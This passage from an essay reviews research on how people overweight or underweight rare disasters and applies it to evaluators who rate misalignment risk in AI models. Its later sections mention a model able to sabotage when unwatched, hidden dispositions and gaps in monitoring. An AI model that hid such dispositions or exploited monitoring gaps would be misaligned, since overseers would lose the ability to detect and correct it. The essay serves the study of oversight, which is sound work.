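Better evidence comes from giving the same person both emotional and unemotional choices. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked 40 students what they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as insomnia and memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, for example one with a 15% chance of fever and another with a 10% chance of insomnia. They also made the same choices with each side effect replaced by the loss of the sum they had named for it. If those sums captured how bad the side effects were, the two sets of choices should have matched, but the students reversed their preference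 46% of the time.

In a later experiment, 96 students had to click on boxes to see the outcomes and probabilities. Pachur and colleagues compared two rules for predicting each student's choices. One was to multiply outcomes by probabilities, and the other was to ignore probabilities and avoid the worse outcome. The second rule better predicted the choices of 21% of students when they could lose money and 76% when they faced side effects. But students facing side effects opened the probability boxes about four times per choice, compared with five and a half times for money, so most of them evidently did not ignore the probabilities completely.

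The 76% is probably too high, because the only alternative was a rule that used probabilities perfectly. *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (Suter, Pachur and Hertwig, 2015) therefore compared the rule that ignores probabilities with prospect theory, which allows people to distort them. The study gave 82 students many more choices. Of the 42 who saw side effects without a price attached, 95% fitted prospect theory best when the choice was about money, and none fitted the rule that ignores probabilities. When the choice was about side effects, 31% seemed to ignore probabilities, 29% fitted prospect theory and 40% fitted neither.

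These experiments suggest that strong emotion makes people less sensitive to probability, and that a minority may ignore it. Suter and colleagues also found that, in the choices about money, students were less sensitive to probability when the losses were more upsetting. But the outcomes were imaginary and fairly mild, and the probabilities were mostly much higher than those in risk reports. Of the experiments described here, only the arsenic and nuclear waste studies tested probabilities as low as one in a million.

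### Dread and unfamiliarity

To study why some hazards seem riskier than others, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on a range of qualities. They found that two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, summarised most of the ratings. Hazards scored higher on dread if people saw them as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfair to those harmed. They scored higher on unfamiliarity if people saw them as new, hard to observe, poorly understood by scientists and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions, and bicycles scored low.

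How dangerous a hazard seems depends greatly on how many people a single accident could harm. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work by Slovic's group in which people rated rare accidents with many victims, such as those at nuclear and chemical plants, as the most dangerous to society. They worried less about hazards that harm a few people at a time, such as the side effects of medicines.

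A catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI model has most of the qualities on both lists. It could be enormous and hard to control, and most of its victims would have had no say in the model's deployment. The hidden disposition behind it would be new and hard to observe. We expect people to rate it high on both dread and unfamiliarity. They could rate "AI" in general quite differently, because many people know it as a chatbot they use every day. Everyday use can make a model familiar without making its hidden dispositions easier to detect.

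### When extra weight is a mistake

Some overreactions are mistakes regardless of what a person values. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite a study in which people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, which include terrorism. Fear can also lead people to choose a greater danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Liang and colleagues note that this led to substantially more deaths than flying would have.

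In other cases, extra weight is reasonable. A family that pays $300 a year to insure a $200,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of destruction is paying more than the expected loss of $200. This is reasonable because the family can afford the premium but might be ruined by losing the house. Similarly, 100 million deaths in one week could be worse than the same number spread over a century, because hospitals, governments and food supplies might collapse and cause further suffering. Human extinction would be worse still in one respect, because nobody would be left to recover.

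These are all reasons to count an outcome as more severe, not as more likely. Suppose an official thinks that 100 million simultaneous deaths are five times as bad as the same number of separate deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of this then counts as 500 expected deaths instead of 100. If new evidence cuts the probability to 1 in 10 million, the figure should fall to 50. An official who still says 500 is neglecting probability, even if the reason for the extra weight was sound.

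The same test applies to outrage. People may reasonably object more to a risk that a company imposes on them than to an equal natural risk. But if the company makes the risk ten times smaller, people should normally want to spend less on removing the rest.

### One large accident or many small ones

People may say that large accidents are especially dangerous without making a special effort to avoid them. Liang and colleagues combined seven experiments in which 841 students played a computer game about disasters. In each of 400 rounds, a student chose a house in one of three villages and earned points, but lost many points if a disaster hit that house.

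One of the three villages was safe. In the second, a disaster happened in 1 round out of 100 and hit 90% of the houses. In the third, a disaster happened in 1 round out of 10 and hit 9% of the houses. Each house in the two risky villages therefore had the same 0.9% chance of damage per round. The screen displayed the risks throughout.

When all three villages had almost the same average payoff, students chose the one with rare, large disasters 30% of the time and the one with frequent, small disasters 29% of the time. When the disasters took away more points, the figures were 23% and 25%. The students evidently had no strong general preference for avoiding large disasters. But they were more likely to move away after a large disaster than after a small one.

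This doesn't contradict Slovic's findings, because his participants rated the danger to society, whereas the students were protecting only their own points. No one lived in the other houses, so the game can't show how people value simultaneous deaths. But the game does suggest that what people do just after a large accident may be a poor guide to what they would choose at other times.

### Why it can help to imagine the worst

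Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that it can be sensible to think about extreme outcomes more often than they happen. They assume that people make decisions by imagining a few outcomes and averaging how good or bad those would be. Someone who imagined each outcome only as often as it occurs would almost always overlook rare disasters.

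In one example, an action such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. The disaster has a value of −1 billion, in arbitrary units, and the other outcomes hardly matter. The expected value is about −1,000, so a sensible person should refuse. But a person who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probabilities would have to imagine nearly 700,000 of them to have a 50% chance of imagining the disaster even once.

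Their solution is importance sampling, the method that Angell and colleagues used on rare harmful answers. A person should imagine each outcome with a frequency proportional to

probability × distance between the outcome's value and the expected value

For the disaster, this figure is 0.000001 × 1 billion, or about 1,000. If the harmless outcomes have a value of zero, they are 1,000 away from the expected value and almost certain to happen, so their figure is also about 1,000. The person should therefore imagine the disaster half the time.

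The person must then correct for imagining the disaster so often, using the same kind of weight as Angell and colleagues. The disaster gets a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.000002, and a harmless outcome gets about 2. If the person imagines one of each, the weighted average is (0.000002 × −1 billion + 2 × 0) ÷ 2.000002, or almost exactly −1,000, which is the right answer.

Without the correction, the person would act as if the disaster had a 50% chance of happening. The argument therefore supports paying extra attention to disasters but doesn't justify every decision that results. Even with the correction, someone who imagines only two outcomes has a 1 in 4 chance of picturing the disaster both times and greatly overreacting. Lieder and colleagues accept that their method is biased towards extremes but calculate that it usually leads to better decisions than imagining outcomes in proportion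 to their probabilities.

They also found that people overestimate an event's frequency more the more extreme it is, as their model predicts. This supports their account of what comes to mind, but it also suggests that people don't fully correct for the resulting bias. Correcting for it requires some idea of the real probability, which evaluators of a hidden disposition are still trying to find out.

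A safety team could sensibly spend half its meetings on a scenario that it gives a one-in-a-million chance, as long as the discussion alone doesn't raise its estimate. Keeping the estimate steady may be difficult, since Sunstein and Zeckhauser report that talking about an unlikely risk makes people more worried about it, even when most of what they hear is apparently trustworthy reassurance.

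## When people give rare hazards too little weight

People also give rare hazards too little weight, especially when they have learned about a hazard from their own uneventful experience. Psychologists distinguish decisions from experience, which people base on outcomes they have seen, from decisions from description, in which someone tells them the probabilities. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study, who treated a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 4%, were deciding from description.

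### Learning from a few cases

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave the same gambles to two groups of 50 students in Israel. One group read the odds on a screen. The other saw only two buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the hidden gamble behind that button. These students could click as often as they liked before choosing which button would determine their pay.

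One problem offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned them by clicking. Another problem offered 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. Again 36% of the students who read the odds gambled, compared with 88% of those who learned them by clicking. The second group seemed to give too little weight to the 20% chance of getting nothing.

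One of the two causes Hertwig and colleagues examined was that students stopped clicking early. They clicked a median of 15 times across both buttons, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw that loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did.

If an event happens in 1% of cases, someone who sees 20 independent cases has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of never seeing it. The other 18% of people see it at least once, so to them it seems to happen at least 5% of the time, five times its true rate. Most people will therefore underestimate the risk and a few will greatly overestimate it, even though the average of everyone's estimates is correct.

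Hertwig and colleagues suggest this may be why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. Parents could read that about 1 child in 14,000 had a seizure after a common childhood vaccination. A doctor who had vaccinated 1,000 children had about a 93% chance of never having seen one.

The other cause was recency. The researchers split each student's clicks into an earlier and a later half, and found that average payoffs in the earlier half predicted 59% of final choices, while those in the later half predicted 75%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes, so recency can reduce its influence even on someone who has seen hundreds of cases.

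The experiment counted outcomes with a probability of 20% or less as rare, a far higher threshold than one in a million. Later studies in which people sampled outcomes before making a single choice have had more mixed results, and in some conditions people gave extra weight to extreme outcomes they had seen. The evidence for underweighting is more consistent when people choose repeatedly and see the result each time.

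### More information, more risk

Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, found that showing people more outcomes could make them give rare events even less weight, which small samples alone would not explain. They had 89 British students choose squares on a grid for 200 rounds. A square in the safe area usually cost 2 pennies and a square in the risky area usually cost 1, but 1 risky choice in 200 cost 200 pennies. The average cost was about 2 pennies in both areas, and the odds stayed on the screen throughout.

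Some students saw only the results of their own choices. Every second round, others also got a summary of the results for all 130 squares in each area. Each summary had about a 48% chance of including at least one 200-penny loss, so these students saw far more such losses than the first group. They still chose the risky area 34% more often. Students who saw the result of one random square from each area chose it 39% more often.

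Yechiam and colleagues think the students noticed mainly how often the risky area did better, which was almost always, and not how bad the exceptions were. Students took slightly less risk just after a summary that included a disaster, but two or more disasters had no more effect than one. When the risky area was worse in about half of the squares, the summaries made no difference.

Two follow-up experiments with American students found smaller effects in the same direction, but neither result was statistically clear on its own. In one of them, the risky area was about 25% worse on average, and students who got the full summaries still chose it 16% more often. The evidence that summaries increase risk-taking therefore comes mostly from the first experiment, but none of the three experiments found any sign that summaries reduce it.

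### How carelessness spreads

One person's carelessness can give other people a reason to be careless too. Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021), in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, had groups of four play a game for 60 rounds. A reckless choice earned 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points the other 2%. A responsible choice earned nothing and carried no risk unless someone else in the group was reckless, in which case each responsible player also had a 2% chance of losing 60 points. The players could see all the odds, and the choices had neutral labels.

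Reckless choices lost an average of 0.22 points a round, but players made them 91% of the time, and 74% of the time in a shorter version with new players. Some of these choices weren't mistakes, because once one player is reckless, responsible players lose an average of 1.2 points a round, more than they would lose by being reckless too. A single player who underweights the disaster can therefore give three others a good reason to stop taking precautions.

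Better evidence of underweighting comes from a version with an extra option that usually earned 2 points but lost 19 points 10% of the time. This option was riskier than the responsible choice and worse on average, whatever the other players did. Players still chose it 62% of the time, and reckless choices fell to 16%.

The extra option represented a health app that usually saves its users time. Plonsky and colleagues argue that people will take precautions that are convenient on ordinary days, no matter how rarely those precautions prevent a disaster. At one nursing home, staff use of a contact-tracing app more than tripled when the app also began to save them a little time each day.

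### Paying nothing or paying too much

In insurance experiments, some people have given a rare hazard too little weight while others gave it too much. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, had people bid real money to insure against losing $4. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at the lowest probability, 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The split appeared again with a $40 loss and lasted through 50 rounds.

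An average can hide a split like this. Suppose four people in five bid nothing to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40, and the fifth bids $2. The average bid is 40 cents, exactly the expected loss, although nobody bid close to that amount.

Earlier laboratory work had suggested that neglect was the more common mistake. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reported that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. This is odd, because insurance is most useful against losses that a family couldn't afford. One proposed explanation is that people don't protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold.

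Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, find it understandable that people ignore hazards below some threshold of probability, because people have a limited capacity for worry and would get little done if they worried about every remote threat. They add that people tend to see insurance as an investment and prefer policies that pay out often. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, so even someone who sensibly weighs that effort against the benefit may not bother.

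However, *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, by Laury, McInnes and Swarthout, found that people bought more insurance against less likely losses when the expected loss and the insurer's markup stayed the same. This makes it doubtful that people generally underinsure against rare losses.

The finding that people pay either nothing or too much for insurance against unlikely losses has held up better. Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas (2002) found it again with large real stakes in *Low-probability insurance decisions*. Whether people paid nothing or far too much depended on how concerned they were, not on how likely they thought the loss was.

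In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger also tested ambiguous probabilities, where people didn't know exactly how likely the loss was. Fewer people paid nothing than when the probability was exact, and the rest paid more. But when the researchers made the ambiguous probability a thousand times higher, people offered almost the same amount, much as probability neglect would predict.

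### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but didn't, partly through luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that people tend to treat a near miss as a success. Participants rated the manager of an unmanned space mission nearly as highly when luck had saved the spacecraft as when nothing had gone wrong. They rated him lower when the mission failed, although his decisions were the same in every version.

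Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen (2011) describe another of these experiments in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*. Participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Three-quarters of those who heard that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who heard nothing about them. Both groups knew the risk was 40%, so the earlier storms should have made little difference. The rover's survival would have been useful evidence of a low risk if nobody had known the risk.

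A near miss can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more precautions when an account of a near miss emphasised how close the disaster had come.

### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after several earlier flights, all of which had returned safely.

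The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster and wrote an appendix on the shuttle's reliability for its report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, he wrote, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

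NASA had completed 24 flights without losing a shuttle. Even if the risk of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance of such a record, so it gave little reason to prefer the managers' estimate. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in every 68 flights.

Feynman also criticised how officials interpreted damage to the O-rings. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which the rings failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

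In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each time a shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers analysed the damage, decided that it was acceptable, and judged the next flight by the new standard. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, thought this explanation put too much weight on culture and too little on power. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather, and the company's managers overruled them after NASA objected. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the O-rings could kill people, so not everyone had come to see the danger as normal.

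Vaughan and Perrow could both be partly right. Years of accepting damage help explain why the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, and the managers' authority explains why the engineers lost the argument. But people study Challenger because it ended in disaster, so we can't use it to estimate how often organisations tolerate similar warning signs without harm.

### Missing what is rarely there

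People can also fail to notice a rare danger in front of them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 1 in 10 did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

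Missed targets also make a hazard look rarer than it is. If 100 of 10,000 bags contain a weapon and a screener misses 30% of them, the screener finds 70. Someone who knows only the screener's results would put the rate at 0.7% instead of 1%. If the screener responds by searching less carefully, the recorded rate will fall further.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these misses are slips. When targets are rare, people get used to answering "no" quickly and sometimes do so just as they notice the target. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of their mistakes.

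Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found the problem harder to remove in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. They concluded that people could still tell targets from other objects but wanted more evidence before saying "yes". When targets are rare, requiring more evidence makes sense if a false alarm is as bad as a miss, but not if a miss could let a bomb onto an aircraft. Several attempts to change how much evidence people required failed, but it worked to interrupt the search with short practice sessions in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right.

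### Which mistake to expect

Whether people give a rare hazard too much or too little weight depends partly on how they learned about it. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year. A buyer who reads that figure has to think about a flood, and may give it too much weight. A neighbour who has lived nearby with the same risk for 20 years has an 82% chance of never having seen a flood, and may give it too little.

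When people have both a stated probability and their own experience, they often seem to rely more on experience, as players did in the games that displayed the odds. Yechiam and colleagues mention earlier research in which adding a description did increase the weight people gave to rare events, mainly among those with little experience. A flood warning will therefore probably do more good when somebody moves in than after 20 years without a flood.

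A vivid event can reverse the effect of years without a flood. If the next town floods, someone who had ignored the risk can suddenly picture the loss and may overpay to avoid it. Kunreuther and Pauly's *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* reports that many uninsured people bought insurance after a loss and said they were unhappy about having been uninsured. But insured people who suffered no loss rarely dropped their cover, so people do not always abandon a precaution after an uneventful period.

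People also give less weight to a risk that seems too small to think about. A 1% yearly chance of a flood becomes a 22% chance of at least one flood over 25 years, and Slovic and colleagues report that people take a risk more seriously when it is stated over a longer period. In the United States at the time, the chance of dying on any one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, but over 50 years of driving it was about 1%. People who considered the lifetime risk were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered one trip. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) describes stating risks over longer periods as promising for flood insurance but leaves open whether the effect lasts.

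Even when people notice a risk, they may not respond in proportion to it. People who ignore risks below a threshold and worry about any risk above it will pay nothing to remove the risks they ignore and nearly the same amount to remove any of the others. Such a person could ignore a one-in-a-million hazard for years, then overpay to remove it after a frightening news report, although its probability never changed.

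These factors are much less useful for predicting what a particular person will do. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019), in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people and used 17 standard models, including a version of prospect theory, to predict their insurance choices. All the models did poorly, often worse than random predictions. In the experiment by McClelland and colleagues, everyone faced the same 1% chance of losing $40, yet some people bid nothing and others bid far too much.

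## Whether these findings apply to AI evaluators

Most people in the experiments on rare hazards were students or members of the public. They chose alone and quickly, with little to gain or lose, and many read an exact probability on a screen. AI evaluators are trained, work in teams for months and write their reasons down. They rarely have an exact probability, and many work for the company that wants to release the model. To judge whether the findings apply to evaluators, we have to look at how these differences affect people's judgments and at how other experts judge risk.

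### How the work differs

According to Bowman, his team spent most of the last months of work on the pilot report gathering information. They imagined the model doing something strange and asked who would see it, whom that person would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. The report came to about 60 pages. A separate Anthropic team with the same information then checked the report's facts and wrote a critique.

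The team were able to discover mistakes and change their argument as they worked, whereas a student choosing between two buttons has no comparable chance. They had wanted to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that staff would stop it if it tried. They gave this up partly because the model was already capable of simple sabotage if nobody was watching, and partly because the company lacked some of the infrastructure needed to stop it. Bowman also mentions a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking, which turned out to matter for two or three of the pathways to catastrophe.

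Consulting other people also prevents some errors. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang describe a repeat of a classic experiment in which participants read about Linda, a woman who sounds like a feminist. About 58% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The error rate fell to 33% when participants were offered a small reward for the right answer, to 34% when they could consult one other participant, and to 17% when they could consult two.

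But the Linda question has a provable answer, so one person who sees the mistake can explain it to the others. Nobody can prove whether the probability of a hidden disposition is 1% or 5%, and a team may settle near the first figure somebody mentions, which psychologists call anchoring. Davies and Roy-Stang report that experts also anchor, and that knowing about the effect doesn't help. In one experiment, listing several reasons why the first number might be irrelevant to the right answer did help. Evaluators who begin with the previous report's "very low" could do the same.

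### Whether experts judge risks more accurately

Slovic and his colleagues compared lay people's risk ratings with those of 15 experts. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while the experts ranked it 20th. The experts also estimated annual deaths more accurately. Many people concluded that experts judge risks by the number of deaths, while the public judges them by dread.

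Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies comparing experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. The studies had not matched the two groups for age, sex or education, all of which affect how people see risk, and most had not checked anyone's accuracy. Gutteling and Kuttschreuter's 2002 study of views on the millennium computer bug also had unmatched groups, with men making up 93% of the experts and 63% of the lay people.

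In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) tested how well insurance underwriters and university students judged the likelihood of life-threatening events. Both groups were quite good at ranking the events by likelihood. The underwriters were somewhat more accurate, but both groups made similar overestimates. Wright, Pearman and Yardley (2000) found that safety managers in Britain's oil and gas industry also saw risks much as the public did.

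In *Aviation Risk Perception*, Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) compared matched groups of 36 experienced helicopter pilots and 28 trainees, all Turkish men who had attended the same military academy. Each man rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The experienced pilots' ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with how often the incidents had happened, where 1 would be a perfect match. The trainees' ratings had almost no correlation (−0.04).

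A correlation of 0.29 is still low, partly because the pilots gave higher ratings to incidents that were more likely to kill someone. Their ratings were also judged against a short record, whose percentages fit a total of 81 incidents with no lightning strikes. By the rule of three, lightning could still account for up to 3.7% of incidents in the long run, the same as the recorded share for a broken tail rotor shaft. The pilots gave lightning an average rating of 49 and the trainees gave it 69, but 81 incidents are too few to show which group was closer to the truth.

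The pilots also said what they would do in five situations, such as flying in bad weather to catch a plane home. Those with more flying hours chose the risky option more often. Thomson and colleagues suggest that skill had made them overconfident, although the experienced pilots were also about ten years older than the trainees. A person can therefore become both better at ranking dangers and more willing to accept them.

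Thomson and colleagues explain the pilots' advantage with a framework by Bolger and Wright. Under this framework, professionals should judge well if the task resembles their normal work and they have good data and feedback on their accuracy. If neither condition holds, there is no reason to expect them to do better than novices. Pilots rarely see an accident themselves, but a committee investigates each one and sends its report to every unit. Risks such as hydraulic failure also stay about the same for years, so what a pilot learned from an old accident remains useful.

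AI evaluators have begun to get feedback of this kind from investigations such as those into the Hugging Face attack. But each new model may fail in new ways, so the lessons go out of date faster. Evaluators also get much more feedback about ordinary misbehaviour and lapses in monitoring than about catastrophes. Their experience should therefore help most with the early steps of a calculation, such as whether staff would notice attempted sabotage, and least with the final probability.

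### When nobody knows the probability

Ambiguity is uncertainty about what the probability is. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather draw from the urn with 50 of each, whether red or black wins $100.

No belief about the unknown mixture can justify both choices. Someone who avoids that urn when red wins must think that fewer than half of its balls are red. They must then think that more than half are black, which would make it the better urn when black wins. Economists call this preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion.

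Professional training doesn't remove ambiguity aversion. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989), professional actuaries and other financially sophisticated people priced insurance higher for ambiguous risks when a loss was unlikely. This aversion weakened as losses became more likely, and it was stronger when they set prices for an insurance firm than when they imagined being customers. Actuaries in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992) also suggested considerably higher prices for a computer warranty when the probabilities were ambiguous. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007), a survey of 78 French actuaries, had a similar result.

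In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) gave 80 American insurers a task closer to an AI evaluator's. The insurers had to price cover for a house that would suffer $100,000 of damage in a flood, hurricane or fire, using estimates from two risk-modelling firms. In one version, both firms put the yearly probability at 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In the last, one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%. Premiums for one year's cover were on average 25% higher when both firms gave the range, and 30% higher when the firms disagreed, than when both said 1%.

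Simple averaging could explain most of this increase. The mean of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who gives both figures equal weight expects to lose $1,250 a year instead of $1,000, which is 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they used $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250. The median premiums, which rose by 50% to 92.5%, are better evidence of aversion.

The same distinction matters for AI. If evaluators think a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 2,000. Reporting that mean is ordinary arithmetic, but treating the risk as worse than an exact 1 in 2,000 would be ambiguity aversion. Anthropic could have been doing either when it raised its rating to "low" because it had become less certain, and readers can't tell which from a rating given in words.

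An insurer can have a good reason to charge extra for ambiguity. If it covers 1,000 houses on one flood plain and has underestimated the probability of a flood, it will lose money on all of them at once. A developer's mistakes are linked in a similar way, because every copy of a model has the same hidden disposition. That shared risk is a reason to take more precautions, but the estimate should still be based only on the evidence.

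Cabantous and colleagues also asked what the insurers thought of the modelling firms. In the fire version, 44% thought at least one firm had done poor work when the two disagreed, compared with 15% when both said 1%. There was no clear difference for floods or hurricanes. Perhaps insurers expect agreement about house fires because they have so much data on them. Reviewers of AI risk reports have far less data, so readers should expect competent reviewers to disagree.

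### Research on biases about AI risk

Davies and Roy-Stang's review is about AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers. It proposes experiments on these groups but reports none. Davies and Roy-Stang selected biases that seemed relevant to AI from published lists, and dropped those with less convincing evidence. They note that researchers have named more than 200 biases, though some are the same bias under different names. With so many named biases, a critic can find one to fit almost any judgement.

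Some biases could also push an evaluator's estimate in either direction. One is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that it could make people overestimate the danger from AI after reading alarming headlines, or underestimate it because nobody can remember a human extinction. Both effects are plausible, so we can't tell from the heuristic alone whether a rating of "low" is too high or too low.

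Their discussion of bets on coloured marbles gives a clearer prediction. People consistently preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles (a 48% chance) rather than at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% (a 52% chance). People seem to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. An evaluator who finds each of eight pathways to catastrophe unlikely might make the same mistake. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of at least one would be about 1 in 125.

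One proposed study would give participants a problem close to the one evaluators face. Researchers would tell them that experts see a 2% chance that a project fails, but that the historical data show no failures. They would then test whether warnings, past examples or practice with probabilities improve participants' decisions. There is some reason for hope, because people in an earlier experiment learned about rare disasters much as Bayes' rule requires, as long as they had no misleading information and no incentive to get the answer wrong.

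The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament and the public gave similar percentages for the chance of extinction caused by AI. This is weak evidence that the two groups reason alike, because the public's answer changed enormously with the format of the question.

### Which findings should carry over

The errors in this table are predictions from the experiments, not measurements of evaluators. The last column suggests a way to test each one.

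| Finding | Condition it needs | Do evaluators meet it? | Expected error | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overweighting of small probabilities | A stated probability and a choice | Seldom when estimating, often when acting on an estimate | Too much precaution | Ask managers what they would spend to remove stated risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Probability neglect | A frightening outcome and a single probability | Partly, since they compare several risks | Response hardly changes with probability | Change the probability tenfold in otherwise identical reports |
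| Underweighting after experience | Many uneventful outcomes | Yes, if they use the model every day | Estimate too low | Give daily users and newcomers the same evidence |
| Treating near misses as successes | An incident that ended well by luck | Yes | Usually too low | Stress the good outcome to one group and the narrow escape to another |
| Missing rare targets | A long search with few targets | Yes, if they read transcripts | Too few incidents found | Plant transcripts that contain known misbehaviour |
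| Ambiguity aversion | An unknown probability | Yes | Too much precaution | Compare an exact risk with a range that has the same mean |
| Underrating "at least one" | Several separate routes to harm | Yes, unless they add up the risks | Estimate too low | Ask for the total before and after estimating each route |

These opposite errors need not cancel out, because they affect different people at different stages. Staff who read transcripts may miss incidents, which makes the estimate too low. Executives who read that estimate may then picture a catastrophe and overreact to the estimate. The company could spend heavily on a frightening danger and neglect another that its staff missed.

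The finding about luggage searches is the most likely to apply to AI evaluators, because searching transcripts for misbehaviour is very similar to searching luggage for weapons. It is also the easiest to test, because each transcript reader makes thousands of decisions. Testing the people who write risk reports is much harder, because a study would need many more of them than work on one report. If a change of wording raised the share of people who call a risk unacceptable from 30% to 50%, researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, whereas the pilot report had four main authors.

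### Pressure on judgement

An evaluator can also publish the wrong rating without making any of these errors. They might believe that a risk is 1 in 1,000 but sign a report that calls it "very low" because a higher rating would delay a release. Training in probability can reduce bias, but it won't solve this problem, because the evaluator already knows the right answer. A developer could check for such pressure by collecting anonymous estimates from its evaluators before they meet and again after publication. If the second set matched the first but not the published rating, pressure would be a more likely explanation than honest persuasion.

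Zvi expects companies to find rationalisations as they rush to release models, and thinks they should honour a threshold even when they believe crossing it "should not count". Anthropic's change to its rules on biological weapons illustrates the concern. According to The Next Web, one threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make novel weapons, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report stated that Anthropic's models may significantly help relevant people but do not meet the new threshold. Zvi considers the new wording a reasonable main scenario, though he worries about ignoring other routes. Even if the new wording is better, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the change had its models been much weaker.

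The August misalignment rating is evidence on the other side. Senior staff disagreed about whether to raise it, and the more cautious side won.

Who becomes an evaluator can also bias the estimates. People who worry about AI are more likely to want a job in AI safety, which could push estimates up. But those who think nobody should build such models may refuse to work for a developer, or leave, which could push that developer's estimates down. Worry about AI in general also doesn't always lead to a high estimate for a particular model. Evan Hubinger has that general worry, but according to Bowman, the internal review that Hubinger helped write agreed with the pilot report's "very low" conclusion.

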